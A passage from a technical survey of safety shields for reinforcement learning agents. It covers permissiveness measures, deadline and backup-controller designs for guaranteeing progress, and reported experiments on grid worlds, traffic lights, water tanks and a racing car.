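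**Exploration that fades.** Designers often reduce the rate of exploration as training proceeds. If the rate drops to zero after a fixed number of steps, the guarantee ends there. A gradual decline can also break the guarantee. Suppose the robot has come to prefer "wait" and "back", and at step t it picks a random allowed action with probability 1/t. The robot keeps setting out for Hall as long as it has made no delivery, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But a delivery takes two unpreferred actions in a row, "go" and then "ahead". The probability that the robot takes them at steps t and t + 1 is at most 1/(2t) × 1/(2(t + 1)), and these probabilities add up to 1/4 over all t. The robot therefore never delivers anything with probability at least 3/4. If exploration declined as 1/√t instead, the corresponding sum would be infinite and the robot would reach Goal with probability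 one. Longer paths need an even slower decline.

**Deterministic policies.** After training, engineers often let the agent take its highest-rated action every time. If that action is "wait", the robot waits forever, and the shield doesn't intervene because the goal is still reachable. Leaving some exploration switched on restores the guarantee, but the robot may be too slow to be useful. If it prefers "wait" and "back" and picks at random 1% of the time, it takes each unpreferred action with probability 0.005 and needs 40,200 steps on average to reach Goal from Depot.

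The theorem concerns runs of unlimited length, but training usually happens in episodes with a step limit, after which the environment resets. In the six-move example, a 100-step episode has less than a one in ten thousand chance of succeeding.

### When the agent cannot see its state

So far the agent has known which state it is in. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), it sees an observation instead of the state, and several states may produce the same observation. The agent can track a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in. A shield needs less information, and Junges and colleagues use the belief support, the set of states with positive probability. After each action, the shield collects every state that the action could have led to from the current set and discards those that do not match the new observation.

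Suppose Depot and Hall look the same to the robot, "go" sometimes leaves it at Depot, and an action that doesn't apply in a state has no effect. After "go", the belief support is {Depot, Hall}. The shield blocks "enter" because the robot may be in Hall, where "enter" leads to Room. It allows "ahead". If the robot then sees Goal, it has arrived; otherwise, it must be at Depot.

Two beliefs with the same support are either both winning or both losing, so a designer can solve a game whose states are belief supports. The theorem still applies, because each pair of an actual state and a winning belief support has a path to the target. However, there may be exponentially many supports, and the paths may be correspondingly long. One test environment has 37 states but about a billion belief supports.

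Junges and colleagues avoid listing every belief support. They use a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, to find a simple policy that wins from some belief supports. They then add a shortcut to the model from those supports to the target and search again for a policy that may use it. The winning region grows with each round. This method finished on all twelve test instances within 15 minutes each, while a standard model checker finished on three.

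### Experiments under partial observability

Carr and colleagues tested these shields in six grid environments.

| Environment | Task | States | Time to compute shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks | deliver a valuable rock, avoid dangerous ones | 331 | 19 s |
| Refuel | cross the grid without running out of fuel | 270 | 6 s |
| Evade | reach an exit despite a faster robot | 4,232 | 142 s |
| Avoid | reach a corner past patrolling robots | 5,976 | 167 s |
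| Intercept | catch a robot before it leaves | 4,705 | 116 s |
| Obstacle | cross a maze of traps from an uncertain start | 37 | 2 s |

They trained agents with five deep learning algorithms: DQN, double DQN, PPO, a discrete version of SAC, and REINFORCE. Most episodes were limited to 100 steps, and those in Evade to 350. For REINFORCE, they counted how many of 5,000 episodes broke the specification, averaged over the six environments.

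| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from how the shield is built. The shield also often had a large effect on learning speed, which its design does not guarantee. In Obstacle, an agent moving at random without a shield crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, a random agent could not crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps, so the learner saw successful episodes from the beginning. In Avoid, an agent without a shield learned to stay in a corner that the patrols could not reach and never went for the goal. Its average reward was −100, while the best possible was 991.

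Some of this benefit might come from the belief support, which shows the agent where it could be, rather than from the shield. To check, Carr and colleagues gave some unshielded agents the belief support as an extra input. This helped, but less than the shield did. In Obstacle, an unshielded agent given the observation, the belief support and the list of actions the shield would allow still did much worse than a shielded agent given only the observation. Even with the shield, DQN and double DQN had trouble finding the best policy in Intercept.

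In the last two settings of the table, the shield was fully active for the first 1,000 episodes. When it was then removed abruptly, the agent had never learned to avoid the actions the shield had blocked. In the gradual version, the probability that the shield applied at each step fell from 1 to 0, so the agent encountered the penalties for unsafe actions gradually. That agent's reward stayed close to that of an agent with a permanent shield. Phasing out an overly strict shield may be a good approach for tasks that tolerate an occasional violation, but the formal guarantee no longer holds once the phase-out begins.

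The shield hardly helped in Evade. A random agent reached the exit in about 1% of episodes without the shield and only 8% with it, although the theorem says a shielded agent will eventually reach the exit with probability one. The shield rarely blocked anything, and most of the moves it did block had a very small risk of collision, so an unshielded agent could usually make them safely. REINFORCE improved only marginally with the shield.

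In Refuel, the shield was a disadvantage when episodes were very short. An unshielded agent often reached the goal in under 13 steps by risking running out of fuel. The shield sent the agent back to recharge whenever it might run out, so a shielded agent could need several attempts, and short episodes ended before it succeeded. The disadvantage faded as episodes grew longer.

### Building the shield in parts

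For larger environments, even the SAT-based method runs out of time. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, split the environment into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and compute a shield for each. Each part also includes, as final states, the states outside it that the agent can reach in one step. If a part does not contain the goal, its local target is an exit to a part from which the agent can reach the goal. At runtime, each local shield tracks its own belief support, and the agent may take only actions that all the shields allow.

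Computing the shield in parts reduced the computation time on a 10-by-10 Obstacle grid from 598 to 55 seconds. On a 20-by-20 grid, computing a single shield had not finished after 100,000 seconds, while computing the parts took 1,605. The paper reports that it can handle environments two orders of magnitude larger, but the gain in its listed state counts is smaller. The largest model that a single shield covered has 10,368 states, and the largest model of known size that only the composed shield covered has 49,235. One Evade instance was too large for its states to be counted.

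The agent never violated the specification with either kind of shield. During learning, 90% of runs succeeded with a single shield, 75% with the composed shield, and 25% with none. After learning, 95% succeeded with either shield and 40% without one. In small environments, the composed shield slowed learning slightly. In large environments, where no single shield was available, agents with a composed shield clearly outperformed unshielded agents.

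The paper proves that the composed shield avoids forbidden states, but not that a fair agent behind it will reach the goal. For that it gives only a procedure. A proof would have to show that every exit a local shield counts as a success is also a winning state in the next part. If Depot and Hall formed one part of the robot's map and Room and Goal another, both Room and Goal would be exits from the first part, but the robot can complete its task only through Goal. The procedure also extends each part backwards to include states that lead into it, which may catch such cases, but this has not been proven.

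## How much freedom can a shield leave, and how is it measured?

A shield that only keeps the robot in its winning region relies on the agent to take "go" and "ahead" eventually. To guarantee deliveries for every agent, including one that always prefers "wait", the shield must sometimes block actions that are harmless in themselves. Designers want to block as few of these as possible, because any of them might earn the agent more reward, and because spare options help when an action becomes unavailable at runtime. Whether a single shield can allow everything the task permits depends on the objective.

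A pre-shield is a multi-strategy, which assigns a non-empty set of allowed actions to each finite history. A run is consistent with a multi-strategy if the multi-strategy allows each of the run's actions at the step where it occurs. A multi-strategy is winning if every run consistent with it meets the objective. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) compare multi-strategies by inclusion, where one subsumes another if it allows every run the other allows. A winning multi-strategy is maximally permissive if it subsumes all winning ones.

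### Safety games have a most permissive strategy

In a safety game with winning region W, let θ* be the multi-strategy that allows action a in state s exactly when Post(s, a) ⊆ W. It is winning because a run that starts in W stays in W and so never reaches an unsafe state.

To see that θ* subsumes every other winning multi-strategy θ, suppose θ allows an action that θ* blocks, and consider the first time this happens on some run. The run has stayed in W so far, and the action has a possible outcome s′ outside W. The environment can pick s′ and then force a visit to an unsafe state. θ therefore allows an unsafe run, so it cannot be winning.

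Any two maximally permissive strategies subsume each other, so they allow the same runs. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) adds that θ* needs no memory.

The proof also covers safety properties that depend on the past, provided the state includes enough history. Cano and colleagues compute shields that limit a vehicle's speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). A limit on acceleration involves three consecutive positions, so the shield stores the last two and checks each possible next one. In general, a shield that limits the k-th derivative must store the last k positions, and it is still maximally permissive.

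### Reachability and Büchi games do not

For the delivery task, let θₖ be the multi-strategy that lets the robot wait at Depot at most k times before each delivery and otherwise allows only "go", "ahead" and "return". Every θₖ is winning, because the robot can delay each delivery by at most k steps.

No winning multi-strategy can include all of these strategies, because it would have to allow "wait" every time, which would also let the robot wait forever. So no maximally permissive winning strategy exists, whether the task is to reach Goal once or infinitely often.

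Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002), in *Permissive strategies*, prove that the same thing happens in every parity game that is not equivalent to a safety game. If a losing run never leaves the winning region, then for each finite beginning of the run, some winning strategy follows it and then switches to a strategy that wins from there. A multi-strategy that subsumed all of these would allow every finite beginning, and therefore the whole losing run. So a maximally permissive winning strategy can exist only if every run that stays in the winning region wins.

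A multi-strategy can exclude a run only by blocking an action at a particular step, so the infinite runs it allows always form a safety property. "Visit Goal infinitely often" is not a safety property, so a winning multi-strategy can allow only some of the runs that satisfy it.

Inclusion is still useful for comparing two particular shields. For example, θ₅ subsumes θ₃, so replacing θ₃ with θ₅ removes none of the agent's options. But many pairs are incomparable. If one shield lets the robot wait twice per delivery but never turn back, and another lets it turn back once but never wait, neither subsumes the other.

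### Covering every memoryless strategy

No winning multi-strategy subsumes all the others, but some subsume all the memoryless ones. Bernet and colleagues call these strategies permissive and prove that every parity game has one with finite memory. They find it by turning the parity game into a safety game.

Let nₚ be the number of states with odd priority p. Suppose a run visits such states nₚ + 1 times without meeting a higher priority in between. Then it visits one of them twice, and p is the highest priority on the loop between the two visits. A memoryless multi-strategy that allows this loop once allows the agent to repeat it forever and so lose. Every memoryless winning multi-strategy therefore allows at most nₚ such visits without a higher priority in between.

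Conversely, a run that stays within the limit for every odd priority must win, because no odd priority can be the highest one to recur forever. Staying within the limits is a safety property, so the designer can add counters to the state, treat an overflow as unsafe, and compute the most permissive strategy of the resulting safety game.

For the robot, Goal has priority 2 and the other four states have priority 1. One counter is enough. It holds the number of states the robot has visited since its last delivery, excluding the current state, and may not exceed four.

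| State | Counter | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | 0 or 1 | wait, go |
| Depot | 2 | go |
| Hall | 1 | back, ahead |
| Hall | 2 or 3 | ahead |
| Goal | any | return |

Before each delivery the robot may wait up to twice or turn back once. The only memoryless winning multi-strategy allows just "go", "ahead" and "return", so the permissive strategy allows more than its definition requires. This extra freedom depends partly on what the map includes. If the designer deletes Room and Crash before counting, the limit falls to two and the robot has no choices left. A higher limit also produces a winning strategy and allows more, but the non-existence proof implies that there is no highest limit.

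The counter acts as a deadline, and the construction makes it long enough to meet. Neider, Rabinovich and Zimmermann point out in *Down the Borel Hierarchy* (2012) that in any Büchi game with k non-target states, a player who can win can do so while passing through at most k of them between visits to the target. For other parity objectives, the counter need not run all the time. For example, if the robot has to keep delivering only while orders keep arriving, the counter goes up only when an order arrives, and the robot may idle as long as none arrive.

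A parity game with several odd priorities needs a counter for each. Bernet and colleagues treat the counters as the digits of a number. A visit to a state with odd priority p adds one to the counter for p and resets the counters for lower priorities. If the counter for p is full, the visit carries to the counter for the next higher odd priority, as in addition. The counters overflow only when the counter for p and all higher counters are full. A visit to a state with an even priority resets the counters for all lower priorities.

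The safety game contains a copy of every state for each combination of counter values. Any value of one counter can occur with any value of another, since the counter for priority 1 can run through its whole range again each time the counter for priority 3 increases. If ten states have priority 1 and ten have priority 3, each counter has eleven possible values, so the game contains 121 copies of every state. With five odd priorities of ten states each, it contains 161,051 copies.

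The algorithm doesn't have to build all these copies. If the agent can win with some counter reading, it can also win from the same state with any lower reading, so the algorithm only needs to store the highest winning reading for each state. For the robot, the highest winning reading is four minus the state's rank, which gives 2 for Depot, 3 for Hall and 4 for Goal. The computation needs little memory, but in the worst case its running time grows with the product of the counter ranges. Bernet and colleagues also showed that if the counters could be replaced by a memory whose size is polynomial in the sum of the limits, parity games could be solved in polynomial time.

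Neider and colleagues observe that the strategy subsumes every strategy that respects the limits, not only the memoryless ones. They extend this idea to Muller objectives, where an agent may need memory to win. For each set of states that would lose if the run visited exactly those states forever, they keep a score that counts how many times the run has visited the whole set since last leaving it. An agent that can win can always keep these scores at two or below, so their safety game treats a score of three as unsafe. For a game with n states, the safety game has up to (n!)³ states, or 1,728,000 when n is five.

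Strategy templates replace the counters with local rules, and later sections explain how they work and how often shields built on them intervene.

### Charging for blocked actions

Another approach is to measure permissiveness with a number. Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games*, give each action a weight, which the multi-strategy pays as a penalty whenever it blocks that action. If cₜ is the total weight of the actions it blocks at step t, then

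- the penalty of a winning run is the long-run average of c₀, c₁, c₂, … (the limit superior, if the average doesn't settle down);
- the penalty of a losing run is infinite;
- the penalty of a multi-strategy is the supremum over all runs it allows.

To find the smallest possible penalty, they convert the problem into a mean-payoff parity game, in which a player has to satisfy a parity objective and also maximise a long-run average reward. Each step of the original game becomes two moves:

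1. In state s, the player chooses a non-empty set F of actions to leave open, and receives −2 times the total weight of the actions outside F.
2. The opponent picks any action in F and its outcome, and the reward is 0.

The opponent now also makes the learning agent's choices, since the shield has to work whatever the agent does. The factor of 2 compensates for the doubled number of moves, which would otherwise halve the average. The intermediate positions have the lowest priority in the game, so they don't affect who wins. The best average reward that the player can guarantee is then the negative of the smallest penalty.

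Suppose every action of the robot has weight 1, except "enter" and "ledge", which have weight 0 because every winning shield must block them. At Depot, the player can allow {wait, go} for a reward of 0 or only {go} for a reward of −2. A shield that always allows only "go", "ahead" and "return" blocks "wait" once and "back" once in every three-step round, so its penalty is 2/3.

The permissive strategy with a limit of four has a lower penalty. In its worst case, the robot stalls whenever it can. It visits Depot three times, then Hall, then Goal, and the shield blocks "wait" on the third visit to Depot and "back" in Hall. Two blocked actions in five steps give a penalty of 2/5. Raising the limit reduces the penalty further.

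| Counter limit | Waits allowed per delivery | Longest time between deliveries | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 steps | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 steps | 0.40 |
| 9 | 7 | 10 steps | 0.20 |
| 99 | 97 | 100 steps | 0.02 |

If the limit rises after every delivery, the penalty is 0. Every run still contains infinitely many deliveries, but the gaps between them may grow without bound. Bouyer and colleagues give a similar example and note that such a strategy needs infinite memory. They prove that an optimal multi-strategy always exists, so penalties avoid the non-existence problem. However, few designers would want the shield that is optimal for the robot.

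The first version of their game grows quickly, because a state with m actions has 2ᵐ − 1 possible sets F. In a second version, which has polynomial size, the player decides about one action at a time and the opponent says whether it wants to take each action left open. This places the question "is there a multi-strategy with penalty at most x?" in NP ∩ coNP, so both a "yes" and a "no" have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Their algorithm takes time exponential in the number of priorities but polynomial in the size of the game graph and the largest weight.

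### Permissiveness against speed

The table shows a trade-off between permissiveness and speed that no shield can avoid for this robot. Suppose a shield guarantees a delivery at least once every L steps. A robot that always stalls when allowed leaves Depot only when the shield blocks "wait", and reaches Goal only when the shield blocks "back". The penalty is therefore at least 2 in every round of at most L steps, or at least 2/L per step. Halving this minimum penalty requires doubling L, the longest possible delay between deliveries.

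Brihaye and Goeminne (2023), in *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness*, study such trade-offs for tasks where the agent must reach a target once. Each move in their games has several costs, such as time and energy, and the agent tries to keep every total low against an opponent. They apply these games to multi-strategies that must limit both the penalty for the actions they block and the cost of reaching the target.

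If the designer ranks the costs in order of importance, computing the best guarantee takes polynomial time. Without a ranking, there may be many best combinations, in each of which one cost can be lowered only by raising another. Computing all of them takes exponential time, and deciding whether the agent can guarantee a given combination is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. Choosing a deadline first and then minimising the penalty is probably more practical for a shield, since a designer often knows how late a delivery may be but rarely knows how heavily to weigh a blocked action.

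### Permissive schedulers for probabilistic systems

Some tasks have a numerical target, such as "reach the goal in at most five moves on average". In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) compute multi-strategies for such tasks, in models with random outcomes and possibly an opponent. They call a multi-strategy sound if the agent meets the target whichever allowed actions it chooses. Such multi-strategies are also called permissive schedulers.

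The paper uses two kinds of penalty. A static penalty adds up the weights of the blocked actions over all states. A dynamic penalty is the worst-case expected total of these weights along a run, so blocking an action in a state the agent rarely visits adds little to it. In the paper's running example, a robot moves between four locations while a second robot may get in its way. If the first robot may take at most five moves on average, the best deterministic multi-strategy blocks only one action, a move north. If the limit is 16, the multi-strategy doesn't have to block anything.

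A randomised multi-strategy picks the set of allowed actions at random at each step, which can make it more permissive. However, with static penalties there may be no best one. Dräger and colleagues prove this with a waiting loop much like the one at Depot. Suppose the task is to leave Depot and the shield blocks "wait" with probability ε at each step. For every positive ε, the robot leaves with probability one and the penalty is ε. Lowering ε therefore always reduces the penalty, but at ε = 0 the robot may wait forever.

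Very small values of ε are as impractical as very low exploration rates. If the shield blocks "wait" and "back" with probability 0.01 each, a robot that takes them whenever it can needs 10,100 steps on average to reach Goal.

A deterministic, memoryless multi-strategy has to block "wait" at Depot every time. Since there are only finitely many such multi-strategies, one of them must have the lowest penalty, but finding it is NP-hard. Dräger and colleagues use mixed integer linear programming, which optimises a linear function under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. For each action, a 0-or-1 variable records whether the multi-strategy allows it, and other variables hold the worst-case expected reward from each state. The solver finds increasingly permissive solutions, so the designer can stop it early and still have a sound one.

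Their program needs an extra constraint to rule out procrastination. "Wait" leads back to Depot, so it satisfies the basic constraints whatever value the solver gives Depot. With only those constraints, the robot could wait forever for a reward it never collects. The extra constraint assigns a number to each state. In any state with a positive expected reward, every allowed action that earns no immediate reward must be able to lead to a state with a smaller number. "Wait" leads only to Depot, which has the same number, so the solver must block it.

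### Why small risks add up

A permissive scheduler guarantees its target for the whole run, while many shields check a risk threshold separately at each step. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the difference with an agent that can take a safe action A or a risky action B. The probability of disaster within four steps must not exceed 0.1, and a policy meets this limit if it takes B at most once.

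A shield that checks each step separately allows a risky action B if the agent could still meet the risk limit by acting safely afterwards. Each check starts again from the current state and leaves out the risk the agent has already taken, so the shield allows B every time. If B has a 10% chance of disaster each time, taking it four times raises the chance to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

A permissive scheduler keeps track of past risk and blocks B after its first use. The survey article notes that such schedulers tend to be conservative and hard to compute. They restrict an agent because of a risk it has already survived, even if it is now in the same situation as an agent that took no risk. Forbidding B entirely would also work in this example, but in other models a rule that strict can leave the agent with no allowed action. The article favors the step-by-step check, even though it doesn't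 guarantee the overall limit.

### Measuring interference in experiments

Experiments often use simpler measures that an engineer can compute from recorded runs or from the agent's policy.

The **override rate** is the share of steps at which a post-shield replaces the agent's action. It depends on the agent as much as on the shield. A trained agent that no longer proposes blocked actions has an override rate of zero, even behind a very strict shield. So does a robot that waits at Depot forever behind a shield that only keeps Goal reachable. The rate is always zero for a pre-shield, unless the experimenter records what the agent would have chosen from the full list of actions.

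The **share of actions blocked** is the fraction of available actions that the shield blocks, averaged over the steps of a run. It can be computed for a pre-shield, but it changes with the route the agent takes. The shield that keeps Goal reachable blocks two of the four actions in Hall and none in Depot or Goal. The average is 1/6 for a robot that always takes the shortest route, 1/7 for one that chooses uniformly among the allowed actions, and 0 for one that never leaves Depot. Dividing the two blocked actions by the seven state-action pairs in the winning region instead gives 2/7. The measure also treats all actions alike, so blocking "ledge" counts as much as blocking a useful shortcut.

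The **distance between action distributions** compares the agent's policy π in a state with the policy π′ that results from shielding. Two common choices are the total variation distance, ½ Σₐ |π(a | s) − π′(a | s)|, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence D. Suppose the agent gives probability b to the blocked actions, with 0 < b < 1, and the shield removes those actions and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. The total variation distance then equals b, while D(π′ ‖ π) equals −ln(1 − b) and D(π ‖ π′) is infinite.

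Unlike the share of actions blocked, these distances give little weight to actions the agent would rarely take. But they cover only a single step and ignore where the actions lead. If the robot chooses "enter" with probability 0.01 in Hall, blocking it changes the distribution by only 0.01. Without the block, the robot would lock itself in Room after about a hundred visits to Hall on average.

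## When should a shield step in to force progress?

A safety shield can wait until the last step at which it can still prevent a violation. A requirement that a robot "eventually" deliver a package has no such step, because it sets no deadline. Suppose a shield blocks "wait" once a delivery robot has waited 100 times. After 100 waits, a robot that would wait forever looks the same as one that would deliver after 101, so the shield overrides both, although the second needed no help. Any other limit has the same problem. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* treats when to interfere as the main question for liveness.

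Safety shields usually interfere only when necessary. In a delivery task where the agent can always deliver later, a shield that follows this rule never steps in, even if the agent never delivers.

To determine when a shield should step in, a designer has to add to the specification a deadline, a trusted backup controller with a rule for when it takes over, or a penalty for delay and interference.

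### Preserving liveness instead of enforcing it

In 2017 the inventors of shields for circuits found a way to avoid the timing problem. Their method ensures that the shield's safety corrections do not prevent progress the system would otherwise have made, but it does not force the system to make progress.

A shield can easily break liveness while enforcing safety. In one example, an arbiter grants two resources to clients, and a safety rule requires it to grant exactly one of them in response to certain requests. A faulty arbiter keeps granting both at once, which violates the safety rule but still grants each resource infinitely often. A shield that corrects every double grant to "resource 2 only" restores safety, but no client ever receives resource 1 again. Alternating between granting only resource 1 and only resource 2 would avoid this.

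To find suitable corrections automatically, the method solves a game with two conditions:

- the shield's periods of correction end again and again;
- if the system's own outputs satisfy all the liveness properties, so do the shield's outputs.

The second condition holds trivially for a system that makes no progress. Such a shield would not help a robot that waits at Depot forever. The construction therefore guarantees liveness only for systems that already have it, and liveness is hard to establish for a learned agent.

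### Deadlines

To enforce a deadline of k steps, the shield needs a counter d for the steps left and the rank of each state, its worst-case distance from the target. The rule is:

- in state s with d steps left, allow action a if rank(s′) ≤ d − 1 for every s′ in Post(s, a).

When the robot reaches Goal, the counter returns to k. For k = 10, the rule gives the following shield, which always blocks "enter" and "ledge".

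| State | Steps left | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | 3 or more | wait, go |
| Depot | 2 | go |
| Hall | 3 or more | back, ahead |
| Hall | 1 or 2 | ahead |
| Goal | 10 | return |

After a delivery, "return" brings the robot to Depot with nine steps left. It can then wait up to seven times, or go to Hall and back three times and wait once. With two steps left, the shield blocks "wait" at Depot and then "back" in Hall, so the robot reaches Goal on the tenth step.

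To see why the rule works, suppose the rank of the current state is at most d. If the agent isn't at the target yet, some action lowers the rank whatever the environment does, so the shield has at least one action to allow. Every allowed action keeps the rank at or below the number of steps left. When that number reaches zero, the rank is zero too, and the agent is at the target. The rule is also as lenient as the deadline permits, because after any action it blocks, the environment could make the agent late. (For repeated visits, k must also be long enough to get from each target state back to a target.)

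How often the shield interferes depends on k. Suppose the robot chooses with equal probability between "wait" and "go" at Depot, and between "back" and "ahead" in Hall. It delivers once it has picked "go" and "ahead" in a row, which is equivalent to tossing a fair coin until it lands heads twice in a row. The probability that nine tosses contain no two heads in a row is 89/512, so a post-shield with k = 10 has to override the robot in about 17% of rounds. This falls to 2.1% with k = 20 and 0.25% with k = 30. For liveness, all of these interventions are premature, since this robot would have delivered with probability one anyway.

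A short deadline can rule out useful behaviour. With k = 3, the shield allows the robot only one action in each state after its first delivery. If the robot could earn extra reward at Depot, say by sorting parcels while it waits, the shield would forbid that work. With k = 2, no shield exists because a round trip takes three moves.

A long deadline also enlarges the learning problem. The shield itself stays small because it stores one rank per state and a single counter, and changing k requires no new computation. But the allowed actions depend on the counter, so the learning agent should see the counter as well. According to the survey article, learning algorithms that converge on MDPs also converge behind a fixed shield, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP. Here, each state of that MDP pairs a location with a counter value. The robot can reach 2k − 1 such pairs,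 or 19 for k = 10 and 1,999 for k = 1,000, compared with three states without a deadline.

Several deadlines at once are harder to handle than one. Suppose a robot stands between a charger and a delivery point, three steps from each, and has five steps left to reach both. It can reach either in time but not both, because after the first visit the other target is six steps away. Checking each rank separately would not reveal this conflict. The designer has to solve one safety game with a counter for every task, and three tasks with deadlines of 100 steps each produce about a million counter combinations. *Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2023) addresses the problem of synthesis with large deadlines.

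Even short deadlines can require a lot of computation if the shield must also keep its corrections brief. The inventors of circuit shields tested ten common specification patterns, replacing each unbounded "eventually" with a deadline. Some shields stayed small under long deadlines, but for one pattern, a deadline of 12 steps produced an automaton of only 14 states and the shield still took 168 seconds to compute. After an error, that shield must track every state the system may have intended to reach.

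A deadline shield guarantees liveness for any agent and also limits the delay. But it needs finite ranks, and Depot and Hall have none with the sticking door, which opens on half of all attempts. With that door, a shield can at best send the robot to Hall early enough to make a late delivery unlikely. Leaving time for ten attempts at the door reduces the risk to about one in a thousand.

### Backup controllers that take over

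Computing ranks requires finding the best move in every state, which is often infeasible for physical systems with continuous quantities such as speed or water level. The Simplex architecture requires engineers to verify only one simple baseline controller. An advanced controller, perhaps a neural network, normally runs the system. In each control cycle, a switching rule predicts every state that the advanced controller's proposed action could lead to. The action goes ahead if all of these states are in the recoverable region, the set of states from which the baseline controller can meet the specification. Otherwise, the baseline controller acts.

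*Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2023) extends this design from plain safety to requirements such as "whenever p happens, q follows within t seconds". It adds a clock to the model, so the recoverable region depends on the time left. The switching rule then resembles the deadline rule above, but uses the time this particular baseline controller needs instead of the rank.

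A slow backup therefore leaves the agent less freedom. Suppose the delivery robot's baseline controller always waits once at Depot before it sets off. It then needs three steps from Depot instead of two, so it must take over one step sooner. The robot still meets the deadline, but the agent can wait only six times per round instead of seven.

Verification tools also tend to underestimate the recoverable region, which causes needless takeovers. The architecture can enlarge the region while the system runs. When the advanced controller proposes an action that leads outside the region, the software tries to prove that the baseline controller could recover from there. If the proof succeeds, the software adds the new states to the region and allows the action. The longer version, *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (2025), adds a repair step for when the proof fails. This step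 searches for a short sequence of actions that leads back into the region and adds that sequence to the baseline controller.

One test used two connected water tanks. Neither level could exceed 0.8 metres, and if the second tank's level fell below 0.12 metres, it had to reach 0.3 metres within 30 time units. One of the advanced controllers never added any water. Each time the second tank's level fell too low, the baseline controller stepped in as late as it could while still meeting the deadline.

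In a second test, a simulated racing car had to stay on the track and leave any curb within two time units. Computing the initial region took about 20 minutes. At runtime, each check took about 10 milliseconds and each new proof took less than a second. A proof can cover a larger or smaller neighbourhood of the new state. Over 15,000 control cycles, the smallest neighbourhoods tested led to 2,945 extensions of the region and 123 takeovers. The largest led to fewer extensions (803) and more takeovers (268), because proofs about large neighbourhoods fail more often. Repair was far slower, with ten laps taking 4 hours on one track and 18 on the other, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend doing it in a simulator before deployment.

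If the model is right and the system starts in the recoverable region, the specification holds for every advanced controller. But this guarantees only what the specification states. The racing car's baseline controller steers to the middle of the road and stops. A car parked there meets both requirements forever but never finishes a lap. To guarantee progress along the track, the designer would have to add a deadline for progress to the specification and supply a baseline controller that can drive the car along the track.

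*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) presents CALF-Wrapper, which sets no deadline. It switches between a trained policy and a fallback policy known to reach a goal region and stay there. At each step, the wrapper uses one evaluation of the critic (the part of a learning algorithm that estimates future reward) and a random number to choose which policy acts. It needs no model of the environment.

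The approach builds on Lyapunov functions, which control engineers use to measure progress towards a goal. The trained policy stays in control only if it improves a bounded score by at least a fixed amount. Because the score is bounded, the policy eventually runs out of improvements and the fallback has to take over. A policy that stalls loses control because it has stopped improving the score, regardless of how much time is left.

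Malaniya and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, the wrapper inherits the fallback's ability to reach the goal, and they give probability bounds on when the system settles near the goal. In four simulated environments, the wrapper's observed rate of reaching the goal was 100%. The guarantee can be only as good as the fallback. *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (2025), an earlier version of the work, suggests using classical controllers as fallbacks. The wrapper doesn't check for forbidden states or traps. On the delivery robot's map, the trained policy might take "enter" before the fallback gains control, and no fallback can deliver from Room. To prevent this, the wrapper would need a second shield that keeps Goal reachable.

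### Paying for delay and interference

A deadline treats a delivery at step 10 as a success and one at step 11 as a failure. Quantitative shields, which date from 2019, are post-shields that weigh the delay against the cost of interfering with a controller. Each step costs

λ × (interference cost) + (1 − λ) × (behaviour cost),

where the weight λ lies between 0 and 1. A simple interference cost is 1 for each replaced action and 0 otherwise. The costs may also depend on the past, so that a second replacement in a row costs 2, for example.

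The shield minimises the expected long-run average of these costs, assuming the controller acts to maximise it. This makes the problem a two-player game with random moves. An optimal shield can choose its action based on the current state, the proposed action and whatever history the costs depend on, so it can be implemented as a lookup table.

For the delivery robot, assume that another shield already blocks "enter" and "ledge". Let the behaviour cost be 1 for each step that starts outside Goal. In the worst case, the robot proposes "wait" and "back" whenever it can. If the shield never interferes, the average cost is 1 − λ per step. If it always interferes, the robot delivers every three steps. Each round then costs 2λ for two replaced actions plus 2(1 − λ) for two steps that start outside Goal, which totals 2, so the average cost is 2/3 per step for any λ.

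The optimal shield therefore forces deliveries if λ is below 1/3, replacing even the first "wait", and never interferes if λ is above 1/3. At λ = 0.4, the penalty is 0.6 per step for waiting forever and 0.67 for delivering, so the optimal shield lets the robot wait forever. The weight determines whether the robot makes any progress at all, but a designer couldn't tell this from the value 0.4 alone.

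In general, a quantitative shield only optimises a cost, but a designer can guarantee liveness by checking that, from every state, the optimal average cost is lower than the cost of any run that stops delivering. If this holds, an optimal shield can't let the controller settle into such a run. For the robot, the check succeeds exactly when λ is below 1/3.

The first experiments used traffic lights. A neural network controlled two junctions, and a shield at each junction tried to balance the queues in the two directions. The shield's model capped each queue at six cars. The resulting table took minutes to compute. It had 2,592 entries and used about 60 kilobytes, compared with about 3 megabytes for the network.

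In traffic like that seen in training, the shields stopped interfering altogether at λ = 0.5. For most values of λ, they changed well under 10% of the commands. Very low values increased waiting times because a simple shield often overrode a controller that had more information. At λ = 0.4, however, the shield reduced waiting times even in familiar traffic. In simulated rush-hour traffic, which the network had not been trained on, a shield adapted to the heavier direction helped at most values below 0.7.

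In one experiment that tested progress directly, a poorly trained traffic-light controller worked well for about half the simulation and then left the main road on red for good. With a shield, traffic kept flowing, and the shield changed only 20 commands. The designers had not specified that every direction must eventually get a green light. The shield intervened because the queues on the blocked road made it worthwhile. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one simulation, and the shield is optimal only for its simplified model of the junction.

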